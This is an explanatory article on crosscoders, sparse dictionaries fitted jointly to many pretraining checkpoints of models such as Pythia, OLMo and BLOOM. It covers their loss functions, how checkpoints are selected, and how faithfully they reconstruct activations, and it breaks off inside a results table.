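# Crosscoders trained jointly on many pretraining checkpoints of one language model

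## Sparse dictionaries, crosscoders and public training checkpoints

A crosscoder compares the internals of several neural networks by describing them all with one shared list of components, so component 40 in one network is also component 40 in the others. If the networks are checkpoints of a single language model, saved at different points in its training, researchers can study when each component appeared, how long it lasted and whether the model relied on it.

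Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model's weights are adjusted to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Some developers publish copies of the weights saved during this stage, called checkpoints or, in some papers, snapshots. Outsiders can follow such a run without examining the model's internals, by scoring every checkpoint on a benchmark or plotting its loss. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) point out in *Crosscoding Through Time* that these curves show when something changed but not what the model acquired. Crosscoders are one attempt to identify what it acquired.

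### Activations, directions and superposition

As a language model processes text, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, at every token position. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, unlike the model's weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each add their output to the vector they receive. The running total is called the residual stream. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and all layer outputs. This vector has 768 entries in Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million parameters, and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B.

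Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a model represents a feature, meaning a property of the text, as a direction in the space of its activation vectors. One direction might stand for "this token is a plural noun", and the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, cite the success of sparse dictionaries on fully trained models as support for this assumption.

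A space of 768 dimensions holds only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra features by using directions that overlap. The overlap causes some interference, which stays tolerable as long as only a few features are present at a time. Because of the overlap, each entry of the activation vector also takes part in many features, so a researcher learns little from looking at entries one by one.

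### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation x from one place in the model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The standard version consists of an encoding step, a decoding step and a loss, which in slightly simplified notation read:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖Dᵢ‖

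The encoder E compares x with one stored pattern for each unit, or latent, in the dictionary. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so each latent's activation fᵢ is either zero or positive. The decoder D holds one vector Dᵢ per latent, with as many entries as x. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus c. Both b and c are constants learned in training. Suppose that on the word *women* a latent for plural nouns has activation 3, a latent for people has activation 2, and all other activations are zero. The reconstruction is then three times the plural vector plus twice the people vector, plus c.

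The loss has a squared term that penalizes reconstruction error and a sum that penalizes the use of many latents, with λ setting their relative weight. The sum multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, ‖Dᵢ‖. Ge and colleagues explain that without this factor, training could halve every fᵢ and double every Dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Other versions replace the plain ReLU with a threshold or fix the number of active latents directly.

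Dictionaries usually have several times more latents than the activations have dimensions, as superposition would suggest. Bayazit and colleagues use 16,384 latents for the 2,048-dimensional activations of Pythia-1B. Ge and colleagues' largest dictionary has 98,304 latents for the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a ratio of 128 to 1.

The training loss does not guarantee that a latent in the dictionary matches a feature in the model. Researchers usually judge the match by reading the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. For Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues found one latent that fires on the singular noun *woman* and another that fires on newlines. They also found several latents that they could not assign a linguistic role.

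### Why separate dictionaries do not line up

If a separate SAE is fitted to each checkpoint, the latents cannot be matched across checkpoints by number, because the numbering is arbitrary. Reordering an SAE's latents does not change its loss, as long as each encoder pattern moves with its decoder vector. Latent 512 at one checkpoint is therefore no more likely to correspond to latent 512 at the next than to any other latent there.

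The two dictionaries differ in more than the order of their latents. He et al. cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn partly different features, even on the same data. A researcher who sees a latent at step 2,000 and no counterpart at step 3,000 therefore cannot tell whether the model lost the feature or the second SAE divided up the space differently. Matching latents by decoder direction can also fail because the model may keep a feature but move it to a new direction during training.

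Errors of this kind also accumulate. Following one latent through 32 checkpoints takes 31 successive matches. If each match were correct 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about a fifth of the histories would be correct throughout.

### The crosscoder, from layers to models

The crosscoder was developed to address a similar problem with layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic that they asked readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The residual stream carries information forward, so a feature computed in one layer tends to remain visible in later layers, and a separate SAE at each layer has to learn it again. In their hypothetical example, a model combines two features into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs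 describe this with 13 latents and many connections between them, whereas an ideal crosscoder needs only three.

A crosscoder has one set of latent activations shared by all sources, but a separate encoder and decoder for each source. Each latent therefore has one activation per token and a separate decoder vector for each source. For two sources, this amounts to concatenating their activation vectors for the same token and training a single SAE on the result.

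A crosscoder counts a feature as the same across layers when it fires on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues, which fitted one dictionary to all layers, required the direction to stay the same. Letting the direction change mattered in an 18-layer model, where Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents were strongest in one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and that their directions drifted considerably even across layers where they stayed strong.

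A crosscoder's sources can also be whole models. Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with a million latents to the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was tuned from. They compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors, one for each model. The latents fell into three clear groups: those with similar lengths in both models, those with appreciable length only in the base model, and those with appreciable length only in the tuned model. Each single-model group held between four and five thousand latents, about half a per cent of the dictionary. For nearly all the shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in very similar directions, but for a few thousand the agreement was very low or negative. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the single-model latents.

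An open replication on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version produced the same three groups. Its crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens of web text and chat logs. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, an imbalance the replicators could not explain. The crosscoder reproduced roughly 78 per cent of the variance in each model's activations, with an average of 81 latents active per token. The grouping therefore also appears outside Anthropic's models and code, although later researchers traced some of the apparently model-specific latents in such comparisons to the sparsity penalty rather than the models.

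A crosscoder can be trained on more than two models, and checkpoints of one run suit the method well in some ways. They share a tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens), an architecture and a stream of training data, so Bayazit and colleagues can attribute the differences between them to training itself. But checkpoints can differ far more than a base model and its tuned version do. A tuned model starts from its base model's weights and changes little, which is why SAEs fitted to the base model often work on the tuned version too, whereas the first checkpoint of a pretraining run has random weights. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that crosscoders have the advantage over an SAE fitted to one model and reused on the other when the training that separates the two models is long relative to the original pretraining. That reasoning favours a crosscoder for the first and last checkpoints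 of a run, which are separated by all of pretraining, but results on tuned models do not show that one dictionary can cover so wide a gap.

### The open training runs

This work depends on having many public checkpoints, including early ones, and few developers release them. He et al. reviewed the public checkpoint suites before choosing one. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes only after 10 billion tokens. SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart, nearly a third of an entire Pythia training run.

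Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, is the main exception. Its sizes range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and its developers trained them on the Pile, a large English text collection, in a fixed order. The suite's own paper, *Pythia* (2023), counts 154 checkpoints for each model. One holds the untrained weights at step 0, ten follow at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the remaining 143 come every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. (A step is one update of the weights.)

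The dense early checkpoints are useful because much changes early in training. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, tested when Pythia models learn to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text. The ability began to appear after about 1 billion of the 300 billion training tokens and levelled off at about 4 billion in the larger models. Checkpoints saved every 10 billion tokens would have missed the entire change. Ge and colleagues accordingly put 20 of their 32 checkpoints before step 10,000 and spread the other 12 over the rest of training. He and colleagues space their Pythia checkpoints in the same way.

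OLMo-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, continues to about 3 trillion tokens, ten times as far as Pythia, so it suits questions about whether features last. The series that Bayazit and colleagues plot has few early checkpoints, jumping from zero to 2 billion tokens. BLOOM is an open multilingual family, so they can use it to track how features for several languages develop together, but they plot only seven checkpoints of its 1B model, starting at 550 million tokens. (They label the last one 341 billion tokens in the text and 330 billion on the plot.) For OLMo-2-7B, a later and larger model from the Allen Institute, He and colleagues take 32 checkpoints between steps 150 and 928,000 of its main pretraining stage. Its architecture, tokenizer, data and optimizer all differ from Pythia's, and they use it to check whether their results generalize, not as a larger version of Pythia.

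### Converting steps to tokens

Some studies date training events by step and others by tokens seen. Converting between the two is simple for Pythia, because every model in the suite processes 2,097,152 tokens per step (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens). The full run of 143,000 steps comes to 299.9 billion tokens.

Bayazit and colleagues label the final Pythia checkpoint 286B, apparently because they round each training step to 2 million tokens. The final checkpoint is at step 143,000, and 143,000 times 2 million is exactly 286 billion. Their labels 128M, 1B and 4B also fit this rounding, since they correspond to steps 64, 512 and 2,000, all of which exist in the release. With the exact number of tokens per step, 286 billion tokens would fall near step 136,375, where there is no checkpoint. This is an inference from arithmetic, but another explanation is unlikely. *Language Model Behavioral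 Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also rounds a Pythia step to 2 million tokens.

| Pythia step | Tokens, exact count | Label at 2 million a step | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 134 million | 128M | 0.04% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 1B | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 2B | 0.70% |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 4B | 1.4% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 286B | 100% |

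The rounding shifts every date by less than 5 per cent and doesn't change the order of events. Gaps between the chosen checkpoints matter more. Ge and colleagues see most features begin to form around step 1,000. The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues cannot show that moment because it falls between their 1B-token and 4B-token checkpoints. Step numbers also aren't equivalent across model families. The GPT-2 models in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* saw half a million tokens a step, so by step 1,000 they had seen a quarter as much text as Pythia models had at the same step.

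Three studies supply most of the evidence on checkpoint crosscoders. Ge et al. (ICLR 2026) fitted crosscoders to middle-layer activations of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints to study when features form and how this relates to what the model can do. Bayazit et al. used two or three checkpoints at a time from the 1B versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM to find when particular latents start or stop mattering for subject–verb agreement. He et al. fitted their dictionaries not to activations but to the readout matrix, which turns a model's last hidden state into a score for each vocabulary token. They asked when that matrix takes shape and whether it delays information the model already encodes from appearing in its output.

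## How one dictionary is fitted to many checkpoints

To turn a word such as *jumps* in "The fox jumps over the lazy dog" into training data for a crosscoder, a researcher runs the sentence through every chosen checkpoint and records the activation vector at that word's position, always from the same layer. Ge and colleagues use the output of layer 6 in Pythia-160M, about halfway up the model, so their 32 checkpoints produce 32 vectors of 768 numbers for this one word. A checkpoint doesn't need to have been trained on the sentence. Even the untrained model at step 0 produces a vector, which the crosscoder must reconstruct along with the other 31.

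Bayazit and colleagues also use middle layers, layer 8 of 16 in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B and layer 12 of 24 in BLOOM. They cite earlier work that found the more abstract linguistic properties there, while early layers stay close to the input tokens and late layers to the predicted output.

### From many activations to one set of latents

The crosscoder has a separate encoder for each checkpoint, but all the encoders add to the same totals. For each latent, checkpoint k's encoder compares that checkpoint's activation with a stored pattern and returns a number. The sum of these numbers over all checkpoints, plus a constant, is the latent's pre-activation, z. A threshold then turns z into the latent's activation f, and each checkpoint's decoder uses f to rebuild that checkpoint's own vector. In the notation used earlier for the SAE, with a superscript k that labels the checkpoint (it is not a power),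 the plain version reads:

z = Σₖ Eᵏ xᵏ + b

f = ReLU(z)

x̂ᵏ = Dᵏ f + cᵏ

The constant b belongs to the shared sum, while each checkpoint has its own cᵏ.

Suppose there are three checkpoints, early, middle and late, and one latent stands for the verb *jump*. On our word the three encoders contribute 0.1, 0.7 and 1.2, and the constant is zero. These add up to a pre-activation of 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The latent's decoder vectors have lengths 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0. Each decoder multiplies its vector by the same activation of 2, so the latent adds a vector of length 0.2 to the early reconstruction, 1.2 to the middle one and 2.0 to the late one.

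In this example, the early checkpoint supplied only a twentieth of the pre-activation, but its decoder received the same activation as the others. A latent's activation therefore does not measure any single checkpoint's contribution. If the late checkpoint represents a pattern and the early one does not, the late checkpoint's encoder can activate the latent for both, and only the decoder norms show the difference between them.

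Some evidence suggests that a few sources can dominate this sum. *fmxcoders*, a paper on crosscoders trained across the layers of one model, reports that decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers, on average, effectively drove each latent's activation. This result may not carry over to checkpoints, but the checkpoint crosscoder sums its encoders in the same way, so a latent with similar decoder norms throughout training could still get most of its activation from one or two checkpoints.

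### The joint loss

Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimize one loss:

loss = Σₖ ‖xᵏ − x̂ᵏ‖² + λ Σₖ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖Dᵢᵏ‖

The first sum adds the squared reconstruction errors of all checkpoints with equal weights. Checkpoints with longer activation vectors tend to contribute more to this sum because their errors tend to be larger. If the vectors at a late checkpoint were twice as long as those at an early one, the same relative error would count four times as much. To avoid a similar imbalance between layers, Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training their cross-layer crosscoder.

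The second sum is the sparsity penalty. Each product fᵢ‖Dᵢᵏ‖ is the length of the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction of checkpoint k. As in an SAE, including the decoder norm prevents training from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors.

Ge and colleagues also treat the decoder norm as a sign of whether a feature is present at a checkpoint. Because the checkpoints share f, a latent can be present at one checkpoint and absent at another only if its decoder vectors differ in length. Suppose the model at step 64 has no feature for *jump*. The latent still has activation 2 on our word because of later checkpoints, so any nonzero decoder vector for step 64 adds something unneeded to that checkpoint's reconstruction. It also adds twice its length to the penalty, before multiplication by λ. Both parts of the loss therefore push the norm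 at step 64 towards zero.

If the penalty contained fᵢ alone, a decoder vector that improved the reconstruction very slightly, perhaps through a chance correlation, would add nothing to the penalty. The error term would discourage only vectors that made the reconstruction worse, so latents would keep many small decoder vectors at checkpoints where they contribute almost nothing.

### Summing the norms or stacking the decoders

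Because all checkpoints share fᵢ, Lindsey and colleagues point out that the penalty can also be written with the norms collected in a bracket:

λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₖ ‖Dᵢᵏ‖)

They contrast this with stacking all of a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and using its length, √(Σₖ ‖Dᵢᵏ‖²), in place of the sum in the bracket. An ordinary SAE fitted to the joined activation vectors would use this length. The two versions treat a latent that spreads over many checkpoints very differently.

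| Decoder norms of one latent | Summed norms | Norm of the stacked decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at a single checkpoint | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at one checkpoint, 0.1 at a second | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| 1 at all 32 checkpoints | 32 | 5.66 |

The middle row shows why the sum favours latents confined to part of training. Here the latent is already strong at one checkpoint, and adding a weak decoder vector at another raises the penalty by only 0.005 under the stacked norm, compared with 0.1 under the sum. With summed norms, each extra bit of length adds the same penalty however strong the latent is elsewhere. A decoder vector's norm therefore shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint where the vector doesn't reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

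Lindsey and colleagues used the summed version in all their experiments. Its loss also splits into one SAE-style loss per source, so they could compare it directly with the combined loss of separate SAEs. They found that the stacked version gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active latents across all sources. They would consider the stacked version when neither that comparison nor finding latents specific to one source matters. A study of when features appear depends on such latents, and both Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues sum the norms.

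The summed penalty does not itself discourage temporal splitting, the division of one lasting feature among several latents, which can make an old feature look new. If a feature lasts through all 32 checkpoints with norm 1, a single latent that represents it throughout has a penalty of 32. Two latents that fire on the same words, one covering the first 16 checkpoints and the other the last 16, have the same total penalty, 16 + 16 = 32. Under the stacked norm, the penalty would be 5.66 for the single latent and 8 for the pair. Ge and colleagues argue that splitting remains unattractive because it uses up latents that could represent something else, but that pressure weakens as the dictionary grows.

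A latent confined to one source also does not necessarily represent a single concept. When Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared whole models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, they found that latents exclusive to one model tended to fire often and respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret.

### A gate that includes the decoder norm

Bayazit and colleagues keep the plain ReLU, so a latent is active whenever its pre-activation is above zero. Ge and colleagues object that ReLU combined with the plain penalty produces many weak activations that are mostly noise. They use JumpReLU, an activation function that sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Each latent learns its own threshold, τᵢ. In an ordinary SAE the test would be whether zᵢ exceeds τᵢ, but Ge and colleagues first multiply zᵢ by the latent's decoder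 norm at the checkpoint in question:

fᵢᵏ = zᵢ if zᵢ ‖Dᵢᵏ‖ > τᵢ, and 0 otherwise

With the pre-activation of 2 from the earlier example and a threshold of 0.5, the gate gives these results:

| Checkpoint | Decoder norm | Pre-activation × norm | Activation | Length added to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Late | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |

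On a token with pre-activation 2, the latent is on at any checkpoint where the norm is above 0.25. At the early checkpoint the norm is 0.1, so the product is 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the latent is off. A plain ReLU would have let it add a vector of length 0.2. At this checkpoint the latent is on only for tokens whose pre-activation is above 5.

The checkpoints therefore share a latent's pre-activation, but its activation can differ between them because Ge and colleagues apply a checkpoint-specific gate. They introduce this gate in an appendix, while their main equation uses a single f for all checkpoints. The gate affects L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Ge and colleagues can count active latents separately at each checkpoint, and they report the average across checkpoints. In the crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues, a latent that fires on a token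 counts as active at every checkpoint, even those where its decoder vector is negligible, so L0 values from the two studies are not directly comparable.

Ge and colleagues designed the gate to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive at particular checkpoints, since a strong enough pre-activation can still open it. They acknowledge the drawback that a latent truly absent at a checkpoint keeps a small positive decoder norm there instead of a norm of zero. This is probably because once the gate has closed for every token at a checkpoint, the latent adds neither error nor penalty there, so little remains to shrink its decoder vector further. If a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and its pre-activation never goes above 10, any norm below 0.05 keeps the gate closed, so the norm could settle just under 0.05 at a checkpoint where the latent does nothing.

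A gate's output jumps from zero to its full value at the threshold, so an ordinary gradient can't be used to determine which way to move the threshold. Ge and colleagues use straight-through estimation, a standard workaround that substitutes an approximate gradient near the jump. This can raise the thresholds too fast, so they start every threshold at 0.1 and give the thresholds a lower learning rate than the other parameters, a tenth of the main rate for Pythia-160M and three tenths for Pythia-6.9B.

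### Three ways to penalize activity

The joint loss above uses an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of what it penalizes. Researchers would prefer to penalize the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and gives the optimizer no gradient. L1 is a substitute that does provide a gradient, but it penalizes a latent that contributes a vector of length 10 ten times as much as one that contributes a vector of length 1, even though each is a single active latent. The penalty therefore pushes down strong, useful activations along with weak ones.

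Ge and colleagues replace the product fᵢ‖Dᵢᵏ‖ with its hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is almost equal to its input for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. In the example, the L1 penalty under plain ReLU is 0.2 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.4 before multiplication by λ. With the gate and tanh, it is 0 + 0.83 + 0.96 ≈ 1.8, close to 2, the number of checkpoints where the latent is active. If the pre-activation tripled to 6, the L1 penalty would triple to 10.2, but the tanh penalty would rise only to about 2.5. Most of that rise would come from the early checkpoint, where the gate would now open. Small products are still penalized at nearly their full size, so the penalty still pushes weak decoder vectors to shrink.

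Their third ingredient is a frequency penalty, aimed at latents that fire on a large share of all tokens. For each latent and checkpoint, Ge and colleagues average the tanh values over a batch of tokens. The result, ω, is a rough estimate of how often the latent is active at that checkpoint. The full sparsity term is then:

λ Σₖ Σᵢ ωᵢᵏ (1 + ωᵢᵏ / ω₀)

The constant ω₀ sets the frequency at which the extra factor starts to matter. If ω₀ were 0.1, a latent active on 1 per cent of tokens would add 0.011 to the sum, barely more than without the factor. A latent active on half of all tokens would add 3.0, about 270 times as much, although it fires only 50 times as often. The term therefore favours latents that respond to something specific over latents that are active on nearly every token.

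### The two recipes compared

| | Bayazit and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1B versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM | Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B |
| Checkpoints per crosscoder | 2 or 3 | 32 |
| Activation rule | ReLU | JumpReLU with the decoder norm in the gate |
| Sparsity penalty | L1, λ = 2 | tanh and frequency terms, λ = 0.3 |
| Latents | 16,384 | 6,144 to 98,304 for 160M; 32,768 for 6.9B |
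| Training text | 400 million tokens resembling each model's own data | 800 million tokens of SlimPajama |

The two values of λ are not comparable, because λ multiplies a quantity that keeps growing with the activation in one recipe and a quantity that levels off in the other. Bayazit and colleagues also raise λ gradually from zero over the first 5 per cent of training, which gives latents time to become useful before the full penalty applies.

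A crosscoder can only learn latents for patterns that occur in its training data, so the choice of text matters. Bayazit and colleagues reason that a model's behaviour reflects the data it learned from, so they sample text from the Pile for Pythia and from Dolma, OLMo's own training collection, for OLMo. BLOOM's training data, ROOTS, is spread across many repositories, so they instead sample mC4, a multilingual web collection, and match the proportions of the ten most common languages in ROOTS. English makes up 35 per cent of this sample, or about 140 million tokens, and Hindi 2 per cent, or about 8 million. The BLOOM crosscoders therefore have far less text from which to learn latents specific to Hindi.

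Ge and colleagues use SlimPajama, a broad text collection, whereas Pythia was trained on the Pile. If a kind of text is common in the Pile but rare in SlimPajama, Pythia may have features for it that the crosscoder has little chance to learn. On the other hand, their crosscoders are trained on twice as much text, and the largest has six times as many latents.

Ge and colleagues also initialize every checkpoint's decoder with the same matrix and every encoder with the transpose of its decoder, so each latent initially reads from the same direction it writes to. Each latent therefore starts with the same direction and strength at all 32 checkpoints. Any difference between checkpoints in the finished dictionary arose because it lowered the loss. The shared initialization probably helps keep a latent's decoder vectors aligned across checkpoints, but it cannot guarantee that they end up representing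 the same thing.

### Choosing the checkpoints

Each added checkpoint requires another encoder and decoder, so neither group uses all the available checkpoints. Ge and colleagues choose theirs by a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on any particular task. They use all 20 checkpoints that Pythia offers before step 10,000 and 12 later ones, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000 and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000.

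Bayazit and colleagues can fit only two or three checkpoints in each crosscoder, so they look for the points in training where the model changes most. They combine two measurements. The first is accuracy on subject–verb agreement at each available checkpoint. For Pythia and OLMo, the test items come from BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, the model should give *have* a higher probability than *has* after "The octopi". The second measurement is the cosine similarity between the middle-layer activations of every pair of checkpoints on the same test items. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

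In Pythia-1B, accuracy rises from about 50 per cent (chance) to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and the activations change markedly over the same period. A smaller bend in the curves at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learns agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across a distracting clause. After 4 billion tokens accuracy stays flat. Bayazit and colleagues therefore select the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, and add the final checkpoint to see what the fully trained model has kept.

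OLMo-1B changes in stages. It jumps first at 2 billion tokens, adjusts further at 4 billion and levels off near 33 billion. Its activations keep shifting up to 3 trillion tokens, a change that accuracy barely reflects. On MultiBLiMP, a multilingual grammar benchmark, BLOOM's accuracy jumps in every subtask within the first 6 billion tokens and flattens after 55 billion. The size of the jump varies by language.

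| Model | Selected checkpoints, in tokens seen | Three-way crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B | 1B, 4B, 286B |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T | 4B, 33B, 3T |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B | 6B, 55B, 341B |

Each model has one crosscoder for every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and one for the last three checkpoints. Each crosscoder is trained with three random seeds, for 36 runs in all. The pairwise crosscoders are used to check the conclusions from the three-way ones, and they are the only ones that include each model's earliest checkpoint.

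This procedure puts the few available checkpoints where they are most informative about agreement, but it makes the sample depend on that one ability. Bayazit and colleagues choose checkpoints at which agreement improves and then study the latents that matter for agreement, so we should expect some turnover among those latents between checkpoints. If another ability developed between 4 and 286 billion tokens, the Pythia crosscoders could show only that its latents emerged somewhere in that gap. Bayazit and colleagues list the dependence on checkpoint selection as a limitation.

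Ge and colleagues' schedule avoids that dependence but overrepresents early training. The joint loss counts each checkpoint once, so 20 of its 32 reconstruction terms come from the first 7 per cent of training. Eleven of those 20 come from step 512 or earlier, before most features begin to form, and the models at steps 0, 1, 2 and 4 span four weight updates. Eight terms come from the last two-thirds of training, from step 47,000 on.

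The loss adds up the reconstruction error at every checkpoint, which affects which features get a latent when there are too few latents for all of them. A latent for a feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end can reduce the error at 21 checkpoints, while a latent for one that forms after step 47,000 can reduce it at seven at most. If the two features are equally strong and equally common, the first latent lowers the total error more. A small dictionary should therefore underrepresent late features, and a larger one should do so less. This follows from the form of the loss, but Ge and colleagues did not measure it.

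The three-way crosscoders also give early training disproportionate weight. Two of the three reconstruction terms come from the first 1.4 per cent of training for Pythia, and from about the first 1.1 per cent for OLMo. Weighting each checkpoint by the stretch of training it represents could correct this. But in the schedule of Ge and colleagues, the 11 checkpoints up to step 512 would then share less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so the loss would barely penalize poor reconstruction of the period in which the model changes fastest.

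## What joint training costs in fidelity and computing

A crosscoder uses one set of latents for all its checkpoints, so it may reconstruct each one's activations less accurately than an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone. If it fails to represent a feature, researchers can't use it to tell when that feature formed, which would weaken any history of the model's features. Joint training also needs far more memory than training a single SAE.

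### What the fidelity measures miss

L0, the average number of active latents, measures sparsity. At equal reconstruction quality, a lower L0 usually means a more compact description, but L0 doesn't measure what the latents respond to. A dictionary can lower its L0 by using one latent for two features that often occur together, which makes both features harder to study.

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄:

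explained variance = 1 − Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

Both sums run over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. Common features with long vectors dominate the sums, so the score can stay high even when rare features are lost. For example, if a model's activations have a total variance of 100, a feature that occurs on one token in a thousand and adds a vector of length 5 contributes about 0.001 × 25 = 0.025 to that total. Missing forty such features would lower a dictionary's explained variance only from 0.90 to 0.89, even if each of them determined the model's prediction whenever it occurred.

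ΔCE measures how reconstruction errors affect the model's next-token predictions. To compute it, researchers run a checkpoint on some text, replace the activations at the chosen layer with their reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and record how much the next-token loss rises. An error in a direction that later layers ignore lowers explained variance but does not change ΔCE. But ΔCE is an average over tokens, so if failing to reconstruct a rare feature raised the loss by 3 on one token in a thousand, ΔCE would rise by only 0.003.

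ΔCE also depends on how far a model's loss can rise. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, the Gemma 2 2B replication described earlier, therefore also reports the share of loss recovered, which compares ΔCE with the increase in loss from setting the activations to zero. If zeroing them raises the loss by 8 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.5, the share recovered is 1 − 0.5/8, or 94 per cent. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well.

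The size of the test sample matters too. The replicators computed L0 and explained variance on 4,096 activations, and the loss measures on 40 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in a sample of 4,096, and if it doesn't appear, losing it would not affect the score.

### One joint dictionary against 32 separate ones

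Ge and colleagues report explained variance and L0 only in plots. In the plot for their crosscoders, explained variance ranges from roughly 0.78 to 0.90 and L0 from roughly 50 to 120, so the dictionaries leave roughly a tenth to a fifth of the variance unexplained. Wider dictionaries explain more variance at the same L0, or the same variance with fewer active latents.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder with 24,576 latents to each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. Performance was similar across layers, including the middle one, although some layers got sparser descriptions and others more accurate ones.

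To measure how joint training affects fidelity, Ge and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of the 32 checkpoints with the same settings. The crosscoder achieved comparable explained variance and L0 at every checkpoint, even though each SAE should have an advantage because all its latents serve a single checkpoint. They also compared the two methods on the final checkpoint over a range of L0 values, and the crosscoder did slightly better.

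This is the best available evidence that one dictionary can cover a whole training run. Sharing latents may still reduce fidelity, but the crosscoder's extra information could offset that loss in this comparison. An SAE computes its latents from one activation vector, while the crosscoder combines 32 vectors for the same token. If overlapping features make the final checkpoint's vector ambiguous, the other 31 can help identify which features are present. The settings used for both may also have suited the crosscoder better than the SAEs. Testing a crosscoder with latents computed from only one checkpoint's activations would help separate these effects.

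The September 2025 preprint by Ge and colleagues does not report ΔCE. Their plots show that a crosscoder reconstructs activations about as well as separate SAEs do, but not how well the model would predict text from those reconstructions. Their later attribution experiments do not measure this either, because the method keeps the reconstruction error as a separate term and adds it back to the activations.

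### The rise in loss at 1B scale

Bayazit and colleagues report ΔCE for every checkpoint in every crosscoder. Each row below averages the three seeds, and the ΔCE columns are in the same order as the listed checkpoints.

| Model | Checkpoints (tokens seen) | ΔCE, first | ΔCE, second | ΔCE, third | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B | 0.00 | 0.07 | – | 88 | 9 |
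| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B | 0.05 | 0.18 | – | 214 | 1 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B, 286B | 0.15 | 0.48 | – | 190 | 9 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B, 286B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 215 | 19 |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B | 0.08 | 0.20 | – | 184 | 0 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B | 0.14 | 0.21 | – | 227 | 0 |
| OLMo-1B | 33B, 3,048B | 0.16 | 0.35 | – | 182 | 425 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B, 3,048B | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 225 | 101 |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | 211 | 6 |
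| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B | 0.14 | 0.29 | – | 112 | 8 |
| BLOOM-1B | 55B, 341B | 0.18 | 0.18 | – | 96 | 12 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B, 341B | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 118 | 19 |

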